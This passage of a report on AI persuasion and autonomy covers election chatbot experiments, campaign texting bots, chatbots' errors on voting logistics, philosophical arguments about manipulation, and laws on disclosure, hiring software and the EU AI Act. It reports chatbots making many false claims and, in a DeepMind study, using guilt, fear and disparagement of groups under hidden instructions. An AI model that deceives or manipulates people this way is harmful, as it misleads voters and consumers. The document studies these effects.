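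The number of false claims rose faster than these percentages did, because this model also made more claims overall. With the instruction, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which at least nine or ten would be inaccurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which about two would be inaccurate. A voter who talked to the fact-heavy version would hear more true claims, but also over four times as many false ones.

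The falsehoods don't seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to make many factual claims may run out of accurate ones. If so, developers could make these chatbots more truthful without making them less persuasive, though nobody has yet shown this for the most persuasive models.

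Readers are poor at noticing the errors. In the experiments with debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims also went with a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones did. (Whether persuasion by large numbers of mostly true claims respects autonomy is a separate question.)

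Lin and colleagues found that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning candidates in all three countries. In the American experiment, the published estimates imply that the pro-Trump chatbot's first message scored about 35 points lower for accuracy than the pro-Harris chatbot's, and that the gap shrank to about 9 points by the last message.

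These scores call for some caution because the AI that assigned them sometimes penalised opinions as well as errors. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Kamala Harris's transparency and to another praising Donald Trump's integrity, partly because it judged them biased. Part of the difference between the chatbots' scores may therefore reflect how they argued rather than how many facts they got wrong.

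### Changing minds and getting people to act

A campaign needs people to vote, donate or volunteer, and those who agree with it may still not act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation.

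Conversations averaging seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about a neutral topic. These are large effects, though signing a petition takes much less effort than voting.

The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The correlation between a combination's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. With so few points to compare, a moderate correlation could still exist. A result of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.8.

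Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 points when the model could combine several techniques, such as helping people plan when to act and asking for small commitments first.

One reason for the difference is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signatures increased mainly among those who did. Someone who has long opposed nuclear weapons doesn't need another argument against them, but may need to be asked to sign and sent the link.

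The American election experiment showed signs of the same thing. Among Harris supporters who weren't already certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 5 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for Trump supporters was 4 points. The researchers measured only what people said they would do, not whether they voted.

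Chatbots can also persuade people to give money. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with experts, participants talked to an AI or a canvasser and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p. When participants made a new decision about donating four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

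The petition results suggest that campaign chatbots shouldn't be judged by opinion surveys alone. The small benefit of personal data, estimated at 0.43 points, was measured on opinions, so it is unclear whether it applies to behaviour. A profile could be more useful for finding supporters who haven't yet acted than for persuading opponents.

### Texting voters in 2026

The texting bots that campaigns use to find out what voters want can also try to persuade them. In one of the largest known examples, the group Defend Our Courts used a chatbot from the company Convos to promote Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. The bot introduced itself as a virtual assistant and invited questions about her record. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the group texted more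 than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied. These figures come from Defend Our Courts itself. Deseret News gives similar ones and adds that the conversations took place in less than three weeks.

Taylor won by 20 points, according to America Votes, a group that welcomed her victory. That doesn't show that the chatbot helped her. A rough estimate of its effect is:

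votes gained = people messaged × share who reply × change in the share voting for the candidate

About 0.9% of the people messaged in Wisconsin replied. The experiments give some idea of how votes might change. The share of Americans who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2 percentage points after they talked to the chatbot that promoted her, and the equivalent share for Mark Carney in Canada rose by 5 points. The table applies these figures to 1.1 million people and adds two more optimistic cases.

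| Share who reply | People who reply | Change in votes | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 10,000 | 2 points | 200 |
| 0.9% | 10,000 | 5 points | 500 |
| 5% | 55,000 | 5 points | 2,750 |
| 10% | 110,000 | 10 points | 11,000 |

If every extra vote came from the opponent, the margin would change by twice as much. Even then, Taylor would gain only 400 to 1,000 votes in the first two rows, while her 20-point lead was 200,000 votes for every million people who voted. The chatbot almost certainly didn't decide this election, though a few hundred votes can decide a very close one.

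Marty Santalucia gave the reply rates of 5% and 10% for Vector Political's bots. But he also told NPR that the company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, as Javaid reports. That is about one conversation per 100 texts, close to the rate in Wisconsin. These figures may be compatible with the reply rates if each voter received several texts or if many replies never became conversations.

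The estimate could be too high for several reasons. Researchers paid participants to take part, whereas someone who gets a campaign text can send one angry reply and stop. Those who reply may already support the candidate. Texts are also usually short, and an AI held to short messages was about 4 points less persuasive in the experiment with debaters. People may also be more sceptical of a campaign's chatbot. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's mistaken beliefs about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

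It could also be too low. Many voters know little about candidates for a state court, and chatbots seem to have larger effects on people without firm opinions. The formula also leaves out the 99% who never replied. If the first text alone won over one in a thousand of them, it would gain about 1,090 votes, more than the conversations gain in either of the first two rows.

Defend Our Courts could have measured the total effect by leaving a random group of voters off its list and comparing them with the voters on it, using a survey to find out how people voted or official records to find out whether they voted. No randomised test of a texting chatbot in a real election appears to have been published.

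More campaigns are trying the technology anyway. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had reached about half that number. Republicans have been quicker to adopt AI than Democrats, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reports that one Republican operative expects AI agents to phone voters too. Phone calls might lead to more long conversations if people stay on the line.

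### Voters who ask a chatbot for advice

A campaign has to interrupt people and hope they reply, but someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has already started the conversation. That person may also trust the answer more because it doesn't come from a candidate.

Older voting advice websites typically ask everyone the same questions and compare the answers with party positions that staff collected in advance. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* explains that an LLM with web search needs less of this preparation and can adapt to how much a voter already knows. The LLM can also invent information or favour one side without making this clear.

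Chatbots can get even basic voting information wrong. The NPR report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the November midterm elections. In the test, 14% of answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If all seven answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 8%.

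Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

A chatbot that gives someone the wrong registration deadline can keep her from voting without changing her opinion of any candidate, because she may not discover the mistake until it is too late. She can check a deadline on an official website, but it is harder to check a judgement about which candidate suits her.

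Personal details can make a bad recommendation more convincing. Matt Lusty, a political consultant in Utah, told Deseret News that in 2024 he asked ChatGPT whom he should support as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate, falsely citing an endorsement from Trump. The answer matched what Lusty had said about himself, so a voter who really held those views would have had little reason to doubt it.

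A popular chatbot could influence far more votes than a texting campaign. If five million voters asked the same chatbot about an election and its answers moved 0.5% of them towards one candidate, that candidate would gain 25,000 votes, more than twice the highest figure in the Wisconsin table. This could happen even if nobody intended the chatbot to favour anyone. The example is hypothetical, because the experiments described here tested chatbots instructed to persuade, not ordinary ones answering voters' questions.

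Such a bias would also be hard for voters to notice. Two neighbours who tick the same boxes on a voting advice website get the same result. If they use a chatbot instead, they may get different answers because of how they phrased the question or what the chatbot has stored about them, and neither will see the other's answer.

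## Whether personalised influence undermines autonomy

A voter who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot may have learned something, or the chatbot may have bypassed her judgement. Counting the people who change their minds doesn't show which has happened. Critics argue that personalised influence often bypasses people's judgement and so makes their choices less autonomous.

### The argument and its defenders

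In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A choice is autonomous only to the extent that nobody has bypassed the chooser's own reasoning.
2. Personalised systems influence choices in ways that people do not notice, or would not endorse if they did.
3. The choices that these systems influence are therefore less autonomous.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A bank that prints its loan terms in larger type influences customers in a way few of them notice, but the larger type helps them reason. The argument also requires the premise that the hidden or unwelcome influence of personalised systems bypasses reasoning. The argument's defenders support this premise in different ways.

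Susser and colleagues emphasise that the influence is hidden. Profiles can reveal when a person is vulnerable, apps can reach her at that moment, and she no longer pays attention to the design of apps she uses every day. She may then pursue an aim she hasn't chosen, or act for reasons she wouldn't recognise as her own. In one of their examples, the ride-hailing company Uber reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal. A driver who then works another hour may think the decision was entirely hers. Susser and colleagues add that many people probably understand such tactics, so not every case is manipulation.

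Yeung objects that anyone who deliberately exploits people's mental shortcuts treats them with contempt, as if they could not make reasoned decisions about their own lives. She also worries that the algorithms are secret and that one company can use them on millions of people at once. In an experiment published in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether the emotions in other people's posts affected what those users posted.

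Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, defends the broadest version of the claim that personalised influence undermines autonomy. She coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for a business model in which companies record people's private experience, use it to predict their behaviour and sell the predictions. In the *Harvard Gazette* interview "High tech is watching you" (2019), she argues that competition for better predictions led companies to intervene in behaviour as well as observe it, and that they learned to "tune, herd, and condition our behavior" towards profitable outcomes. In her view, this takes away people's "right to the future tense", the ability to imagine a future for themselves and make it part of their lives now.

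Zuboff's version is the hardest to support. She says companies know everything about us, but their profiles are often wrong about income and personality, and tailoring a message to a profile usually adds little to its effect.

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock dispute the assumption that manipulated people must have lost autonomy. They think critics treat lost autonomy as part of the meaning of manipulation, when it is something to look for in each case. In their example, an imaginary app called Breakthrough reminds users of their goals and points out where social expectations have influenced them. A user called Cordula drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She has thought about her reasons and endorses them, so she seems autonomous, yet Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her.

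It is doubtful that Cordula is being manipulated, since she chose the app for this purpose and it gave her reasons to consider. But they are right that showing a system is manipulative does not show how much autonomy its users have lost.

### Ordinary influence and small effects

Every choice has outside influences, and few people would say that a voter lacks autonomy because her parents, neighbours and newspaper affect her politics. Susser and colleagues argue, however, that people can usually allow for such influences, but only if they know about them. If the voter knows that her brother-in-law sells solar panels, for example, she can discount his views on energy policy.

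This reply explains why hidden influence is worse, but it overstates how well knowing about the influence protects people. A chatbot that steered people towards one of two novels still had a large effect on those who noticed the steering. The reply also narrows the original argument, because it gives little reason to object to an advert whose purpose and targeting are obvious.

Another objection is that an influence that rarely works can't undermine many people's autonomy. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, raises it against what he calls the "control argument", the claim that technology captures people's attention automatically, that they can't prevent it, and that this loss of control harms them. White answers that most targeted adverts fail, and adds that psychologists now doubt the old division between attention that people direct and attention that something grabs.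 Past rewards, moods and motives also affect what a person notices, so a phone alert doesn't simply take over a passive user. The 2020 election experiment fits his view, since removing all political adverts from people's Facebook feeds had no detectable effect on their votes.

However, a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose a lender shows an advert to a hundred people when they are short of money, and one of them takes out a loan she would otherwise have avoided. The average effect is one percentage point, but she may be repaying the loan for years. Some average effects are large, as when a persuasive chatbot more than doubled the share of readers who chose sponsored books. White's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that technology controls people in general, but not the claim that particular systems sometimes bypass people's reasoning. When they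 do, the cause may be hidden selling rather than the use of personal data.

### Facts, later approval and good advice

Political chatbots were most persuasive when they gave people facts and evidence, which looks like rational persuasion. But the version of GPT-4o that made more than 25 claims per conversation got over a third of them wrong. In a nine-minute conversation, that is about one claim every twenty seconds. A voter has no time to check them, so she is reasoning from unreliable information.

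Even accurate facts can give a one-sided picture. A barrister also argues for one side, but the jury hears the other side before it decides. Persuading a voter with many facts can respect her autonomy if the facts are accurate, the persuader is open about its aim, and she has time to hear the other case. Theories of manipulation differ on whether a campaign is manipulative when it openly uses facts only because they persuade. Susser and colleagues would not call this manipulation, because nothing is hidden. Klenk might, because the campaign doesn't care whether the facts show her good reasons for her vote.

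People also often stand by a choice after learning what influenced it. Most of the readers who had kept their e-books instead of taking a dollar still kept them after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. This is useful evidence because those readers knew what had happened and could easily change their minds. A customer's satisfaction is much weaker evidence if nobody has told her about the influence, which may have affected her satisfaction as well as her choice. Even informed approval is never conclusive. Klenk and Hancock point out that one can always ask how someone came to approve of her choice, and then how she came to approve of that.

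Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation does some harm even to a person who benefits from it. They imagine someone who has struggled with a bad habit all his life and one day finds it gone. He would be happy, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed him. They accept that a large benefit, such as saving his life, could outweigh this harm.

Good advice seems a harder case for the critics, because it can improve people's decisions. When a chatbot promoted the better of two investment funds, the share of investors who chose it was about 24 percentage points higher. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, because he wants his home to reflect his own taste. This is a good reply for furniture, and perhaps for novels, but hardly anyone chooses a fund with higher fees to express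 their personality.

A stronger reply is that many investors evidently couldn't tell good advice from bad. When the same chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by about 29 points, so the quality of their decisions depended on whoever had instructed the chatbot. Advice supports a person's autonomy more if she can check it, for example because the chatbot lists both funds' fees.

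### What users agreed to

Yeung doubts that accepting the terms of service amounts to meaningful consent, though companies can cite it in their defence. According to one estimate she cites, reading every privacy policy a person is asked to accept would take 244 hours a year. A notice that fully explained how a company uses data would overwhelm most readers, while a short one would leave out what they need to know. Companies also think of new uses for data after collecting it. Facebook, for example, had probably not thought of its emotion experiment when it wrote the terms that the users in it had accepted.

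Yeung also argues that a person who agrees to share her data has not thereby agreed to let a company deceive her. Suppose Facebook ranked posts to help its favourite candidates. Users would not learn this from a notice that its algorithm promotes the company's commercial success. If the notice stated that the feed encourages them to favour those candidates, anyone who kept using Facebook might have consented. But most people would not read it, and some would find it hard to leave a site that all their friends use. Consent is much more convincing when a shopper switches on recommendations based on her past purchases, knows roughly how they work and can switch them off.

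### Unused power and small effects that add up

Some arguments against personalised influence, including one about power, do not depend on it having a large effect on anyone. A tenant can reasonably object to her landlord keeping a key to her flat even if he never uses it, because her privacy depends on his goodwill. The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar object on similar grounds to a few technology companies having the means to influence whole populations without legitimate authority to do so.

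Yeung discusses the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's idea of "digital gerrymandering", in which a platform uses its data to influence an election. For example, it could remind only one party's supporters to vote, without deceiving them or changing anyone's opinion.

Newspaper owners have long had political power too, but anyone can buy a newspaper and see which side it supports, whereas each user of a platform sees only their own feed. A more serious difficulty is that a platform has no power over people unless it could influence them if it tried, so the argument needs evidence that it could. Some evidence comes from X, where switching on the ranking algorithm shifted several of users' political opinions by about 4 to 7 percentage points, apparently without anyone designing it to do so.

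Another argument is that tiny effects on individuals can add up. Suppose candidate A is about to lose to candidate B by 498,000 votes to 502,000. If a platform persuades 2,500 of B's voters (one in 400 of all voters) to switch, A wins by 500,500 to 499,500. An experiment comparing how people voted would need about 300,000 people in each group for its 95% interval to exclude an effect of zero, so most experiments would be too small to detect an influence that could decide a close election.

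Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation", which has little chance of changing any particular person's behaviour but can change what a group does. They think each person has only a minor complaint, partly because an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect. This is debatable, since a fraudster who emails a million people, expecting a handful to reply, does not seem to respect them more than one who carefully picks ten. Their main concern, that a small number of people gain power over collective decisions, doesn't depend on this point.

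They also argue that merely believing in manipulation harms democracy. Voters who think an algorithm controls their opponents' opinions have little reason to debate those opponents. This would be true even if the algorithm had no effect, so people who exaggerate the power of online manipulation may do some of the same damage.

White suggests that the harm may build up within a person. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's work, he argues that automated influence can change what people value, and so what they pay attention to, without controlling them. A runner who posts her routes online, for instance, might gradually come to care more about other people's reactions than about running. This would threaten autonomy more deeply than one unwise purchase, because people use their values to judge their choices. It is also harder to demonstrate, since experiments have not established that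 commercial recommender systems cause lasting changes in taste.

The arguments about power and collective decisions do not mainly concern the individual's reasoning. A voter who thinks clearly and ignores every advert can still object that a company could decide the election.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure whether people changed their minds or behaviour, not whether the AI manipulated them. Akbulut and colleagues measured both. Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. People first said how much they supported a policy, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred.

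About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to promote one side. For half of them, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, while for the other half it was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. The table, calculated from the published results, shows how many of those who had initially leaned towards the opposite side switched.

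| Subject | Read cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was most effective in finance, where it also changed what people did with real money. The share who invested part of a bonus in their chosen strategy was 52% after reading cards, 60% after talking to the AI with a hidden goal and 62% after talking to the AI told to manipulate. In public policy, the AI raised the share who signed a petition but had no statistically significant effect on the share who gave money. In health, it had no significant effect on behaviour. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health may have made it duller to talk to, and participants did find it more repetitive on that subject. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they took the form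 of reviews from focus groups.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may be a poor guide to results in another.

An LLM checked the AI's replies about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and turning people against a group. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and no such instructions. Using the tactics more often did not make the AI significantly better at changing opinions, getting signatures or raising money.

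One likely reason is that the tactics had different effects, so a total count combines tactics that may help with tactics that may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the AI may have turned to guilt when somebody was already resisting.

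Ordinary arguments may also account for most of the persuasion in both versions, since other experiments have found information to be especially persuasive. Errors in counting the tactics could also have hidden a relationship. The LLM was about 95% accurate on clear examples of the tactics, but it agreed with human judges on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

Instructing the AI to manipulate people did affect the results in some of the other studies. In conversations about health, 55% of people switched sides when the AI had these instructions, compared with 41% when it did not. The researchers did not count manipulative tactics in those conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent manipulation explains the difference.

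The autonomy argument requires separate tests for whether a chatbot tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. A company could truthfully report that its chatbot changes few minds even though the chatbot tries to frighten or shame thousands of customers. By the researchers' definition, each attempt is a process harm even if it fails. The study did not test whether personal data makes such attempts more effective.

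### How the complaint differs between buying, hiring and voting

The five questions about an influence have different answers for different decisions. The table applies the questions to three findings: chatbots that steered readers towards sponsored books, biased AI recommendations that changed whom people chose to interview, and a political chatbot that made many claims, some of them false.

| Question | Book buyer | Job applicant | Voter |
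|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden? | Usually, since only 22% noticed a bias | Yes, she rarely learns what the AI recommended | No, but she can't easily tell which claims are false |
| Does it bypass or distort her reasoning? | Yes, by playing down the other books | No, but it can distort the recruiter's | Partly, by giving her false premises |
| Would she endorse it? | Some readers did not once they knew | Probably not if it counted against her | Probably not if she knew about the errors |
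| Does it shrink her options? | No | Yes | No |
| Who controls it? | The shop or platform | The employer and its software supplier | The campaign |

The book buyer's main complaint is that the chatbot secretly steered her. She could have chosen any book in the catalogue, but it affected how she saw the alternatives while she thought it was helping her.

*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) presents its results as a threat to the autonomy of the person making the decision. Participants showed no clear racial preference without AI, but mostly favoured whichever group a biased AI recommended. If the choices made without AI reflected participants' own beliefs and values, as Wilson and Caliskan assume, the AI displaced those values to a large extent. But participants could see the recommendations and were free to ignore them. They may not have noticed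 the bias, though, and a recruiter who wants to be fair would probably disown her choices if she learned of it.

The applicant has a different and usually more serious complaint. The AI has made her less likely to get an interview without influencing her reasoning, so she cannot get that chance back by thinking more carefully. If the recruiter follows the recommendation willingly and fully understands how it works, the recruiter's autonomy is intact, but the applicant has still lost the option of an interview.

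The voter in the chatbot experiments knew that the AI was trying to persuade her, and she could still vote for anyone. Her complaint is that the persuasion can be poor and that its quality varies between voters. In the American election experiment, the chatbot promoting Trump made less accurate claims than the one promoting Harris, so two equally careful voters could get very different information to reason with. If a campaign's chatbot talks to each of them privately, neither knows what the other was told, and rivals and journalists can't easily correct what it says.

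Labelling every sentence about a book as "sponsored" would partly address the buyer's complaint. But a similar label on a job score would not get the applicant an interview, and disclosing that a campaign is using a chatbot would not make the chatbot's claims true.

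## Disclosure, user control, human review and legal limits

Laws on personalised influence mostly make companies disclose it, let people switch it off, require a human to review decisions, or ban certain practices. Many of these rules are new or have yet to take effect. There is more evidence about whether companies comply than about whether the rules help people make their own choices.

### Disclosure

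People who know about an influence can try to allow for it. Since 10 November 2025, companies that set prices with an algorithm using New Yorkers' personal data have had to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted* (2026) calls this the first such law in force.

Only New York's attorney general can enforce the Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act. She must first give a company the chance to correct its notices and can then seek up to $1,000 per violation, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026). She doesn't have to prove that the missing notice harmed anyone. Insurers, many financial institutions and some subscription prices are exempt (Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*). In January 2026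 she wrote to the grocery delivery company Instacart, suggesting that its notices might not be clear and conspicuous enough (Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*).

The notice doesn't include other people's prices. If the seller of the online course offered three buyers prices of £10, £7 and £4, all three would see the same sentence, and even the buyer offered £4 might leave in annoyance. No published experiment appears to have tested how the notice affects shoppers. The notice could affect companies more, since a shop that expects customers to dislike it may decide to charge everyone the same.

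The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires each advert to carry a label showing who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether it was targeted. Online, a campaign can use personal data to target people only if they provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to its use for political adverts. It cannot profile them using sensitive data such as their ethnicity or political opinions. A voter who got an advert about hospital waiting times because of her age and district could therefore find out why, and would have agreed to the targeting beforehand.

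In practice, she is unlikely to see such an advert on the largest platforms. Google and Meta stopped carrying political adverts in the EU around the time the rules took effect, and both complained that the rules were unclear and hard to apply. Campaigns can still publish ordinary posts, and recommender systems still determine who sees them. Removing political adverts from Facebook before the 2020 American election had no detectable effect on votes, so their withdrawal may not change many votes in Europe either. But it could hurt new parties, which get less news coverage and have fewer other ways to reach people.

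US rules on campaign chatbots vary by state. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in their first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may require disclosure too. Disclosure prevents voters from mistaking a bot for a volunteer, but it won't necessarily make the bot less persuasive. Participants in the election experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views. A sales chatbot also kept most of its influence when the books it was promoting were labelled as sponsored.

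### User control

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main factors their recommender systems use and how users can change them. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. The DSA also bans platforms from using profiling to show adverts to people they are reasonably certain are children, and from basing adverts on sensitive data such as health or religion.

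A setting that turns off profiling protects only users who find it and can keep it on. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it. Until then, the apps had switched back to the profiled feed when users reopened them.

There seem to be no official figures on how many Europeans use these options. On X, about a quarter of the Americans in the 2023 feed experiment already used the chronological feed, a tab at the top of the screen. Opting out of targeted adverts in the United States used to take more effort, because people had to notice a small icon and follow it to an industry website. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Shaoyin Du found in 2020 that only 0.23% of the adverts shown went to people who had opted out. The two groups differ in many ways, but the extra effort probably made some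 difference. The small number of people opting out doesn't show that the rest were happy with targeting, because many may not have known they had a choice.

The default setting therefore matters. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the Digital Fairness Act, which covers features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. It would mostly require companies to let users switch these features off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights writes that the Commission considered having them off by default. It rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and make services less pleasant to use. Among people who told the Commission that they wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred having to switch the features on. People who answer a consultation probably care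 more about the subject than most users, so this doesn't show what the public wants.

*Hyperpersonalisation* (2025), from the Dutch financial regulator AFM, advises banks and investment firms to let customers decide at any time, and separately for each use, whether they want personalisation. Customers could then go back to the ordinary version of an app and see whether the personalised one was better. Under the same advice, firms should never put their commercial interests ahead of the customer's, and should watch for side effects. For example, an investment app that keeps promoting shares like the ones a customer already owns could leave her with a poorly diversified portfolio.

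These recommendations create no new legal duties, and there is little practice to judge them by. The Dutch firms that the AFM interviewed mostly made small adjustments for broad groups, such as customers with a mortgage. The AFM also expects personalisation to make supervision harder, because firms will produce more content and each version will be less visible to outsiders.

### Human review and audits

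An applicant cannot switch off an employer's hiring software, so the law tries to protect her by involving a person in the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions include explicit consent, but the applicant can then usually ask for a human to intervene and contest the result herself.

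An employer might avoid Article 22 by having a recruiter approve whatever the software suggests. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the haulage firm's software may be making automated decisions about the 475 payroll applicants whose CVs nobody opens. But the case was about loans, so it doesn't settle how the rule applies to hiring.

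| Rule | Main protection for applicants | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation, Article 22 | Limits on decisions made solely by software | In force since 2018 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Notice and a published yearly bias audit | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado's new law | Explanation, correction of data and human review after a rejection | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
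| California's privacy rules | Notice, information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out | Employers have until 1 January 2027 to comply |
| EU AI Act's hiring rules | Testing, human oversight and notice | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of their automated hiring tools each year, comparing selection rates by race and sex. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law does not stop employers from using a tool that does badly in the audit. It also applies only when the tool plays the predominant role in a decision, so an employer can fall outside it by giving managers that role (Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*).

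Researchers who checked 267 employers found only 14 published audits and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The other employers may not have broken the law, since some may not have used the tools it covers or may have judged that it didn't apply to them. Most of the published audits met the four-fifths comparison, but the researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable ones. A company's lawyers could reasonably decide that ignoring the law was safer than publishing evidence that could be used in a discrimination lawsuit.

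In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective" (DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026)). The city's agency had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's team found 17 possible violations (RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). According to a summary of the audit reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted a bias audit. An employer that ignored both duties was therefore less likely to get caught than one that published a flawed bias audit. No study appears to have measured whether the law changed who gets hired.

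Colorado passed a more demanding law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect (Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026)). The new version no longer requires a system's impact to be assessed in advance and relies more on rights that apply after the decision. It covers software that "materially influences" the outcome, a broader test than New York City's, and a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could still delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026)).

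The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* requires employers to explain in plain language, within 30 days of a rejection, what part the software played. It also lets the applicant correct false data and ask for meaningful human review. This could help the payroll applicant whose eight years of experience the software had read as two. She would learn that software was involved, which many rejected applicants, including those suing Workday, have struggled to establish. But the firm may have filled the job by then.

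EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the law also exempts many organisations, provides human review only in some cases, and does not let applicants sue. The law excludes tools that only organise or summarise information for certain kinds of human review (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*), and some employers may argue that their ranking software fits this description.

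Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have made clear that discrimination law covers automated hiring systems, and have required employers to keep the relevant records for four years, which could help applicants prove discrimination. The state's privacy regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Under these rules, human review counts as real involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who just approves the top 25 scores would fail this test.

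The EU AI Act classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, check their data and design the system so that people can oversee it. They must also help those overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Employers will have to assign trained staff to oversee the system and tell applicants about it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems.

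Awareness alone may not be enough, since human reviewers have partly corrected some biased recommendations but mostly followed others. Laws can require review more easily than they can give recruiters time for it or a reason to disagree with the software.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments kept it in force and added bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

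An AI system breaks the main rule on manipulation only if it meets several conditions at once. The table applies these conditions to two experiments described earlier, as if companies had used the same chatbots on real customers.

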